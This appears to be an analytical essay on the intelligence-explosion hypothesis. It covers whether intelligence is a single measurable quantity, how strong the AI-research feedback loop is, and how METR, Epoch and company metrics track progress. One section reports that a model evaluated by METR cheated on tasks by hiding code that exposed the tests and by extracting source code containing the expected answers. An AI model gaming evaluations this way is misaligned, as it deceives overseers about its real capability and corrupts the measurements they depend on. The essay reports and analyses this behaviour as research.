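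Thorstad's complaint is strongest against particular arguments, such as Chalmers's use of a comparison between Turing and an average person to support his proportionality thesis. Chalmers wrote that a relatively small difference in their design ability led to the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many people of Turing's time were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. It also isn't obvious that Turing's advantage in design was small. One example can't show that gains will continue in proportion through many generations of machines.

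It is also hard to say which rule sets the burden of proof, because the forecast depends on which past cases are used for comparison. Psychologists have found that people predict their own projects better when they take the outside view, asking how long similar projects took, than when they imagine the details. Hanson applied this method to the singularity by looking at earlier jumps in the rate of growth, which he associated with the first animal brains, the first humans, farming and industry. He concluded that another jump might be overdue and that the economy might then take a week to a month to double. Kurzweil started from Moore's law and expected the existing trend to continue. An online commenter grouped the singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world and said that such beliefs had been right 0 percent of the time.

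All three took an outside view, and they got incompatible answers. Even Hanson, who warned about excuses, doesn't think that growth always continues as before, since he forecasts a change that would transform the world. Yudkowsky goes through about a dozen other cases, including chess programs, chip making, brain evolution and the number of books written after the invention of printing, and finds no single law of growth. He concludes that forecasters should study the causes behind each curve instead of choosing a favourite comparison. That is reasonable advice, but it leaves more room for invented causes, which Hanson was right to distrust.

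### Do sceptics exempt human minds?

Sceptics of the singularity can also be accused of special pleading. *Complexity no Bar to AI* contains a fable about two worms, with 302 neurons each, who discuss whether some creature might surpass them as much as they surpass bacteria. The sceptical worm argues that mazes get exponentially harder as they grow, that each extra neuron would help less than the last, and that a compost heap could never feed such a creature. In the story such creatures already exist, and a week later they flatten the heap to build houses.

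The worm's arguments closely resemble the ones people make about AI, and if they were good, they would have ruled out humans. Anyone who says that diminishing returns would make superhuman intelligence little more useful than ours has to explain why ours is so much more useful than a chimpanzee's. A critic who doesn't is treating the human mind as either an exception or the natural upper limit.

Thorstad avoids this mistake. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, and he doesn't say that anything beyond it is physically impossible. He disputes how fast and for how long their intelligence would grow. Hanson expects superintelligences to exist, and he explains human success by culture, which chimpanzees couldn't accumulate. That explanation may be wrong, but it identifies a relevant difference between humans and chimpanzees.

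Human evolution still poses a problem for the view that each gain in intelligence always requires exponentially more resources. Yudkowsky points out that human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, and that the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take evolution ten times as long as the step before it. He admits this is extremely oversimplified. Evolution also made these improvements over millions of years; the brains didn't redesign themselves. At most, human evolution shows that large gains were available at one stage, not that minds can find such gains for themselves or keep finding them.

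### How strong is the feedback loop now?

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, so researchers can begin to estimate the strength of the loop. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it is roughly the case where *p* is above 1. (They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time.) Their estimate has three steps:

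1. AI algorithms have been getting about three times as efficient each year, meaning that the same result takes a third of the computing power. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so tripling the effort has gone with tripling the efficiency.
2. Tripling the efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort again, without extra people or chips. That works out at roughly 15 percent for each point.

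Cunningham and colleagues then compare this threshold with what has happened at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

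The true figure may well be lower than 9 percent. Staff judged their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimated it. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling would give about 4 percent per point. Research also needs experiments, which use a lot of computing power, so faster engineers don't speed up research by the same amount.

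Other evidence suggests that the loop is closer to the threshold than the average implies. The 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than the earlier ones did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate, in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If we use ten instead of three and change nothing else, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which is below the 9 percent. The best reading of these numbers is still that the loop has not yet reached the threshold, but the gap is smaller than the uncertainty.

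Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee that growth stayed above it. Suppose a model's training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI reduces one of them to almost nothing. Training becomes twice as efficient, and then progress stalls until something improves the other process. Some better algorithms may also be useful only on larger computers. In that case, algorithmic progress would bring smaller and smaller gains once the supply of chips stopped growing.

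Burtsev describes how such a spurt could end. He divides the boost that an improvement gives to later research by the rate at which research gets harder, and calls the result a reproduction number. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1, and fade if it is below 1. In his example, capability runs from 0 today to a limit of 1 for the current approach to AI, and the rate at which research gets harder is 2 divided by the remaining distance to the limit. If the boost stays at 5, the reproduction number falls from 2.5 at the start to 1.25 halfway and 0.5 at a capability of 0.8. Growth would sustain itself until capability reached 0.6, where the number is 1, and then begin to fade unless someone found a new approach with a higher limit.

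This number doesn't have to rise above 1 at any particular level of intelligence, and in Burtsev's simplest model it doesn't depend on the underlying pace of research. A company could make rapid progress while below 1 by hiring more people and buying more chips. It could also be above 1 for some time before anyone noticed an acceleration. The speed at which benchmark scores rise is therefore poor evidence for or against an intelligence explosion.

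The time it takes to build each new system also limits the speed. The first nuclear reactor, which ran in Chicago in December 1942, had a multiplication factor of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky notes that this was slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons arrived late. With the same factor but no need for the late neutrons, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. In Burtsev's model, new AI systems arrive late too, because someone has to design, train and test each one. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a full cycle takes six months, the effect of a small improvement can't double in less than about ten months, however much research is done. Doubling in a day would require a full cycle of about 14 hours.

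## Does an intelligence explosion need intelligence to be a single quantity?

Models of an intelligence explosion usually have a symbol for intelligence and an equation for how fast it grows. If intelligence has many dimensions, it isn't clear what the symbol stands for. Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding editor of Wired magazine, went further and argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

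### Kelly's animals and Davis's review

Kelly thinks technical people picture intelligence like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end and a genius at the loud end, which makes it easy to imagine something much louder than a genius. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla, and says no scientific evidence supports any such ranking. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, far more than any person could, but it does badly at much else. A blog post in The New Atlantis that endorses Kelly's essay adds that dogs read human voices and gestures in ways chimpanzees can't, while crows use tools and dogs don't.

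Kelly predicts that AI systems will exceed people in many dimensions of intelligence, but that no one system will do so in all of them. He compares them to physical machines, which as a class can outrun people, lift more and cut more precisely. After 200 years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at everything physical.

These examples are good evidence against a single order for all animals, but "smarter" can have a meaning without one. Ed Felten replied to Kelly in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* with an example from baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, hitting and several other skills, and every major league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of them. This dominance makes each player better at the position than Felten, however much each skill counts, so the comparison doesn't need a single scale.

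A reader objected that people know which skills a centre fielder needs and can measure them, but have no such list for intelligence. The objection is fair, but it also applies to Kelly, because his prediction that no machine will do everything better than people depends on what "everything" includes.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) had made a more precise complaint in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, his review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He objected that Bostrom writes differential equations for intelligence as if it were a one-dimensional quantity that could grow almost without limit. Davis expected Bostrom to call this a simplification, but thought Bostrom's case for a quick passage from human to superhuman intelligence was much weaker without it.

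Bostrom, following Yudkowsky, says that the gap between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis agrees, but he doesn't think it follows that AI developers will need much less time to close the small gap than the large one. They may know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the mental processes all people share, so the small gap could still take a long time to close.

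Davis also doubts that more intelligence always brings more power. Bostrom attributes human power to a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans and had no such effect. A supercomputer might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no great advantage from it.

### People and chimpanzees

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer this kind of criticism, citing Davis as an example, in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They agree that intelligence isn't a simple scalar, a quantity that one number can describe. They also accept that more computing hardware won't always produce smarter AI, that greater intelligence won't always bring greater power, and that progress can run into bottlenecks. But they see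 no reason for AI to stop near the human level. Animal intelligence isn't a simple scalar either, and people still far outclass chimpanzees.

This is a good answer to Kelly. We can compare people with chimpanzees without deciding where the octopus ranks, and the comparison doesn't require people to be better at every mental task. A squirrel's memory for acorns gives it no power over people, who could draw a map if they needed to find thousands of acorns. A machine with uneven abilities might similarly outclass people if it could work around its weaknesses, or if those weaknesses didn't matter in a conflict.

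The comparison with chimpanzees is less useful for estimating how large such a gap would be. Rob Bensinger's reply to Davis, *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (MIRI, 2015), attributes the human advantage to both intelligence and accumulated knowledge. The knowledge matters a lot, since people with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without farming or writing. An AI system could start with most of what humanity has written down, but its human rivals would have that knowledge too. Unlike chimpanzees competing with us, they could also read the machine's published results and use other machines against it.

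It also matters whether AI systems will be rivals at all. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species" and describe it as a tool that people can and should control. If they are right, a better comparison would be between people with powerful machines and people without them.

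Davis's elephant shows that the choice of animals matters too. Bensinger answers that the advantages Bostrom expects machines to have, such as enormous speed, are far larger than any difference between an elephant and a mouse. He adds that evolution could hardly have produced those advantages, so their absence in nature tells us little. Both points are reasonable, but they are about computers. If we accept them, the comparison with chimpanzees adds little beyond showing that a large gap between two minds is possible. It doesn't support the case for an explosion, because the gap could have arisen without each gain in intelligence speeding up the next.

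### The same progress on two scales

A claim about an explosion is a claim about the shape of growth, and an order alone can't support one. Suppose a forecaster gives the best machine at each moment an intelligence score of

*x* = 1/(1 − *t*)

where *t* is the time in decades from now. A second forecaster prefers the score *y* = 1 − 1/*x*. Any machine with a higher *x* also has a higher *y*, so the two forecasters never disagree about which of two machines is more intelligent. But 1/*x* is 1 − *t*, so *y* is simply equal to *t*.

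| Time, *t* | First score, *x* | Second score, *y* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 |

Two forecasters could rank the same machines in the same order but score their intelligence on different scales. On the first scale, intelligence becomes infinite in ten years, while on the second it rises in a straight line to 1. If intelligence is only ordinal, meaning that only the ranking matters, neither forecast is more correct than the other.

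The same problem affects the exponent *p* in the growth equation, which is supposed to distinguish an explosion from slower growth. In this example, *x* grows at a rate of *x*², so its *p* is 2, while the second score grows at a constant rate, so its *p* is 0. On a ratio scale, *p* stays the same whatever units are used. Switching from hours to minutes, for example, multiplies every value by 60, which can change only the constant *k*.

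Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that without a linear ordering, whatever grows exponentially can't be intelligence. They are right, but an ordering alone isn't enough for intelligence to grow exponentially. Davis's criticism of Bostrom's equations is right for the same reason. Bensinger points out that Bostrom calls the equations illustrations and says that one could instead represent abilities as a surface in many dimensions. This answers the charge that Bostrom believes intelligence is a single quantity, but if the equations are only illustrations, we can't learn anything about real machines from the date at which a curve goes to infinity.

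Sceptics can make the same mistake. Kelly says there is no evidence that AI doubles in power at regular intervals, and that only the resources going into it grow exponentially. Ray Kurzweil told him that AI advances by levels, each requiring an exponential improvement in computation and in the complexity of algorithms. Kelly calls this almost the opposite of an explosion. But suppose each level takes ten times as much complexity as the last. A system three levels up is also a thousand times more complex, and without a unit of intelligence nobody can say which number describes its intelligence. Kelly reports that the experts he asked agreed there was no such metric. If so, he can't know that intelligence isn't growing exponentially.

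With a real unit, such as dollars, we can check a claim about growth. Suppose a piece of research costs $100 today and its price falls in a straight line to zero over ten years. Then *x* is the number of such pieces that $100 buys, and *y* is the fraction of the original price that a buyer saves. At *t* = 0.9, nine years in, the price is $10, so $100 buys ten pieces and the saving is 90 percent. Both numbers are correct, and each follows from the other. No real price would fall all the way to zero, but as the price fell, anyone could check whether the same budget was buying ten times as much research.

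A forecast of an explosion therefore has to be about something like time, output or cost. A forecaster could predict, for example, that the cost of training a model to a stated standard will halve in twelve months, then in six, then in three. This prediction describes accelerating progress and could turn out false. The pace might depend on which standard the forecaster chooses, but rescaling can't make the three-month halving take as long as the twelve-month one.

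### An argument from research skills

Chalmers restated the argument using two capacities, G and H, in place of intelligence. G amplifies itself, in that systems with more of it are at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. His example is programming ability. H is something people care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning, and it reaches any given level once G is high enough. If people can create a system with more G than they have, and nothing intervenes, G will explode, and so will H.

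H can rise much more slowly than G. Suppose a hundredfold gain in H requires a thousandfold gain in G. If each generation has 10 percent more G than the last, the hundredfold gain in H takes 73 generations, while a hundredfold gain in G takes 49. A weak connection between the two therefore delays the explosion in H but does not prevent it.

However, Chalmers still needs a single number when he replaces "intelligence" with programming ability. "10 percent more programming ability" also requires a ratio scale, and programming is itself a mixture of skills. Bensinger notes that it might divide into searching for suitable code and testing the candidates. One programmer could be better at searching and another at testing, so comparing their overall ability would still require deciding how much each skill counts.

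A feedback loop in AI research can be measured in time, without scoring the ability of the researchers or the machines. Suppose an AI system shortens a research project from 100 days to 50, and the project produces a system that shortens the next one to 25. Each project consists of tasks such as writing code, planning experiments, running them and interpreting the results. These tasks are weighted by the time they take, so one that fills 40 of the 100 days matters more than one that fills two.

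The system needs only the skills used in AI research. It could be hopeless at poetry, cooking and comforting a friend, just as someone with weak legs could open Scott Alexander's box of steroids if their grip were strong enough. Kelly says we should imagine a "Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion", in which many strange new kinds of mind appear and none is simply above the others. This is compatible with an intelligence explosion, because if one of the new kinds is good at AI research, it could speed up the appearance of the rest.

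In place of a single scale, MIRI proposes five questions:

1. Will the first superintelligent system come from systems that improve themselves?
2. How much of their improvement will come from an ability, such as programming, that helps to improve that same ability?
3. Will the gains accelerate, or will they repeatedly stall?
4. Will the other abilities that people care about improve too, or will they lag far behind?
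5. If everything accelerates, will it take decades, months or hours?

In the first question, only the word "superintelligent" suggests a scale, and a list of tasks could define that word. An uneven profile of abilities matters most for the third and fourth questions.

### How an uneven profile limits the speed-up

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and a machine makes 90 days of the work go 100 times faster. That work now takes 0.9 days. The other 10 days are unchanged, so the whole project takes 10.9 days, which is about 9.2 times faster than before.

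| Share of the work that runs 100 times faster | Length of a 100-day project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5 days | 2 times |
| 90% | 10.9 days | 9.2 times |
| 99% | 2 days | 50 times |
| 99.9% | 1.1 days | 91 times |

Making a machine even faster at work it already does very quickly adds little to the overall speed-up. If the 90 days' worth of work ran 1,000 times faster instead of 100, the overall speed-up would rise only from 9.2 to 9.9. If the machine stayed 100 times faster but could do 99 percent of the work instead of 90, the speed-up would rise to 50. Once a machine is very fast at some tasks, the pace of research depends mostly on the tasks it can't yet do. This is a better reason to care about unevenness than Kelly's worry about the word "smarter".

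If the remainder stays at 10 percent, the speed-up can't exceed ten times, so the remainder has to keep shrinking for the acceleration to continue. The limit is 20 times with a remainder of 5 percent and 40 times with 2.5 percent.

In general, if machines do a share *s* of the work, the maximum speed-up is 1/(1 − *s*). This has the same form as the first forecaster's score, but here both the share and the speed-up have real units. If *s* rises steadily from 0 to 1, the maximum doubles over the first half of the period and rises tenfold between *s* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.99. Steady progress in what machines can do could therefore produce explosive growth in the speed of research, if the work they take over becomes fast enough.

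### Does the remainder shrink?

Kelly gives the main reason to doubt it. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Nobody can find out how cells age by reading the existing literature and thinking about it, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a cell's metabolism can't be sped up. He says physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run faster than the processes they model, but only because they leave something out, and someone has to check them against the real process at its normal speed.

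Davis had said that running faster only saves time, since a slow machine can do whatever a fast one can if people are willing to wait. Bensinger replied that the time saved is what worries Bostrom. Scientists who thought a million times faster than people could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour. Bensinger is right that such speed would be an enormous practical advantage, because a rival with a slow machine may have lost by the time it finishes.

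But his figure leaves out the experiments. He acknowledges that building a particle accelerator, for example, could matter more than the speed of thought. Suppose only 1 percent of those 115 years consists of waiting for things that can't be hurried. The same progress then takes about 14 months instead of an hour. A century of science in 14 months would still transform the world, though people would have some time to notice and respond.

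Faster thinking can also reduce the amount of waiting. Kelly accepts that simulations help researchers pick the most promising paths. If better planning halved the number of slow experiments in the 100-day project, the ten slow days would become five and the overall speed-up would rise from 9.2 to 17. There would be a strong incentive to cut the slow steps, because they would otherwise take up 92 percent of the shortened project.

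Kelly's examples come from biology and physics, but most AI experiments run on computers, so metabolism doesn't limit their speed. A laboratory can often try an idea on a small model first, though what works in a small model may fail in a large one. AI research is more likely to be slowed by the supply of computing power, which depends on factories and power stations. The remainder therefore seems likely to shrink faster in AI research than in medicine, but there is no general reason for it to shrink to nothing.

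### Does research skill spread?

A machine could become extremely good at AI research and stay mediocre at everything else. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle, and he has two replies. The first is that the abilities only have to go together in some type of system that people can build, as long as the systems that follow are of the same type.

His other, more useful reply is that the machine that designs AI doesn't need an ability itself if it can create another system that has it. For example, a researcher with no musical talent might build a program that composes well. Chalmers suspects that this will connect enough abilities to make an explosion interesting.

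The reply works better for some abilities than for others. To build a theorem prover, the machine needs examples of proofs and a way to check new ones, and a computer can provide both quickly. A system for negotiating peace treaties would have few examples to learn from, and its designer might wait years to learn whether a treaty had lasted. Research skill would probably spread first to tasks that are easy to test, and last to tasks where the results come slowly or the data don't exist. The strong correlations between AI models' test scores suggest that many abilities can rise together, but most of those tests are quick to mark.

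An intelligence explosion could be dangerous even if machines improved at only some tasks. Breaking into computers is close to ordinary programming, and attackers usually find out quickly whether they have succeeded. A machine that excelled only at AI research and hacking could do great damage while remaining useless in a hospital. The benefits people hope for from a singularity, such as cures for all diseases, would require improvement across a much wider range of abilities than some of the harms they fear.

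### Which claims need a scale

Forecasts of a singularity combine claims that assume very different things about intelligence:

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. | A single quantity, on a ratio scale |
| Each generation of machines will be 10 percent more intelligent than the last. | A single quantity, on a ratio scale |
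| Machines will be as far above people as people are above mice. | A single quantity whose gaps can be compared |
| Machines will pass the human level on a particular date. | A single quantity, but only its order |
| A machine will be better than people at every mental task on an agreed list. | Dominance |
| People will have no need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine. | Dominance in every kind of invention |
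| AI will make AI research ten times faster. | Neither |
| Each halving of the cost of a given research result will take less time than the one before. | Neither |
| The world economy will double in months instead of years. | Neither |

The first claim in the table is Thorstad's statement of the singularity hypothesis. Taken literally, it has no definite meaning without a unit of intelligence. Kelly's objection defeats this literal version and the next two claims. The claim about a date requires only that intelligences can be ranked, but even that may not be possible. Felten expects machines to pass people gradually, in one dimension after another, so there may be no particular day when machines overtake people.

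People who use such phrases may still have something sensible in mind. Bensinger imagines a Sumerian merchant 5,000 years ago who predicts that writing will make "society's knowledge level" rise faster and faster. Nobody has found a unit for that either. The merchant would have been broadly right, but he could not have said when the printing press would arrive. A vague quantity can support a forecast of the direction of change, but not of its timing or size.

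Claims about dominance need no unit, but they can be harder to satisfy. Strength in one field can offset weakness in another when scores are averaged, but a machine is not dominant if people remain better in even one field. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, allows some exceptions, since it requires the machine to greatly exceed human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not dispute what the definition requires, but they think developers are much more likely to build systems that mix great strengths with serious weaknesses.

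The claims that need neither a single quantity nor dominance can still be false, because they depend on how much of the work machines can do, whether the slow steps get shorter, and how quickly research gets harder. People also sometimes infer too much from them. If AI shortened a typical research project from 100 days to 11, that would be good evidence that AI research had become about nine times faster, but it wouldn't follow that machines had become nine times as intelligent or that they could negotiate a treaty.

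## What do current forecasts measure instead of intelligence?

Forecasters usually predict when advanced AI will arrive by extrapolating quantities other than intelligence, such as the length of task a model can finish, its score on a collection of benchmarks, or the share of a company's research it does. Some of these measures have proper units, but a model's uneven abilities cause problems for all of them.

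### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure is the time horizon. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks, and defines each task's length as the average time taken by those who succeed. Each AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to each model's results, which gives the model's chance of success at every task length (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

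Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of eight hours, and its odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long:

| Length of task for a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 53 minutes | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 5 minutes | 99 to 1 | 99% |

This model's horizon is a full working day or five minutes, depending on how reliable the model has to be. METR publishes horizons at 50 and 80 percent reliability but not at 99 percent, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

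"Half the time" is also an average that can hide uneven abilities, even among programming tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time is on a ratio scale, but a task that takes people twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard for a machine. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improves slightly within the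 easier range can double its time horizon several times.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.2 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The newest models are hard to place on this trend because they can do most of the tasks. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with the task set it was using in mid-2026. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

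### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In some tasks, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon depends on what METR does with these attempts:

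| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The highest value, 270 hours, is about 4.6 doublings above the lowest, 11.3 hours. At 4.2 months per doubling, a forecaster who started from the highest value would expect every later milestone about 19 months sooner than one who started from the lowest. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

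Counting cheating as failure makes sense when measuring useful work, because a customer who wants a working program gains nothing from one that only passes the tests. But finding the hidden tests takes skill that would also be useful for breaking into computers. A single horizon can't measure both this skill and the ability to do useful work.

### Other kinds of task

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. AI therefore has no single time horizon, and a forecaster who cites one has to say which kind of work it covers.

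The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks hacking tasks separately. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI doesn't know whether they mark the start of a faster trend.

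In AISI's simulated attacks with many steps, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, but a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in only three of ten. The number of steps is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. The hacking and software trends are similar, which fits the strong correlations between benchmark scores, but the two kinds of work are closely related and a computer can check the results of both.

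### Work that nobody can mark automatically

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will transform the economy. Its tasks don't involve other people, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. METR itself had listed these differences from real work. Witkin also objects that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample.

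METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models continued to improve exponentially at some tasks but were weaker at those requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

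OpenAI has published figures for its own research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), between March and October 2026 its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the two figures for each month gives a rough comparison with METR's measure:

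| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80 percent horizon hardly changed. The estimate fits a curve to only two points, and the 80 percent values lie far outside the range OpenAI measured. Still, the difference between the two trends may explain part of a public disagreement. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research and that the gap is growing. His evidence that the gap is growing uses 80 percent reliability. At 50 percent, OpenAI's agents are still far behind the benchmark horizons, but they may be improving nearly as fast.

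### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score called the Capabilities Index. No model needs to have taken all of them, because Epoch can work out how much harder a new test is than an old one from the results of models that have taken both.

In Epoch AI's formula, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

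1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* says how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and an *α* of 0.1. A model at 150 should score 50 percent, and one at 167 about 85 percent. On an easier benchmark, with a difficulty of 120, the same two models should score 95 and 99 percent, so the index needs hard tests to tell strong models apart.

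Like the Celsius scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index has no natural zero, so the ratio of two scores doesn't show how much more capable one model is than another. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch chose to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. In September 2026, Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra 167, which is 11 percent higher than GPT-5's score. If Epoch had set the two earlier models at 0 and 20 instead, Astra would score 37, or 85 percent more than GPT-5. Epoch calls a value on its own "an abstract number".

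Differences between scores mean more than ratios because they don't depend on where Epoch sets zero. The 17-point gap between GPT-5 and Astra is a little smaller than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. But this comparison relies on the logistic formula. A different S-shaped curve could stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another without changing the order of the models.

If abilities are uneven, two models can have the same index and be good at different things. The formula also assumes that the benchmarks have the same order of difficulty for every model. The strong correlations between benchmarks reduce these problems for models whose indexes are far apart, but the index is less reliable for predicting how a model will do at work unlike any of the 41 benchmarks.

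In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring intelligence by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it had to choose between eight equally likely options, which is three bits of uncertainty. Zero bits would mean perfect prediction, so the measure has a natural zero. But as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, it measures only the first stage of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart and scored about the same, because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages. Perplexity is therefore not much help in tracking how much more useful models have become.

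### AI's share of AI research

Some companies measure the feedback loop directly. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work under human supervision. By Anthropic's count, that share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

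A share of work has a true zero, but it also has a ceiling, so the date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The two published values fit both of the following curves. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 100 percent in early 2028. If the odds that Claude leads a piece of work instead grow by the same factor every six months, starting from a share of 1 percent in February, the share will be about 92 percent by February 2027.

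The share also depends on how the company weights the different kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that serve its models. With equal weights, the average is 46 percent. It would be 59 percent if monitoring made up three fifths of the work, and 38 percent if writing the code did, with the other two tasks making up a fifth each.

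OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. Researchers weigh the agents' strengths against their weaknesses when they answer, so nobody has to list the agents' abilities. But the trade was hypothetical, so the researchers didn't have to give anything up.

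METR has tried to measure the result of all this work instead of the share. From August to October 2026, it examined internal data at Anthropic, which has its own index of benchmark scores. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the index had been rising by about 15 points a year, but from October 2025 it rose by about 29 a year, or 1.9 times as fast. The 95 percent confidence interval for that ratio was 1.5 to 2.8. When METR changed its assumptions about the tests' difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

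The index has no natural unit, so the size of each gain depends on the assumed difficulty of the tests. The rise in scores accelerated under every assumption METR tried, but at 1.1 the acceleration would be slight.

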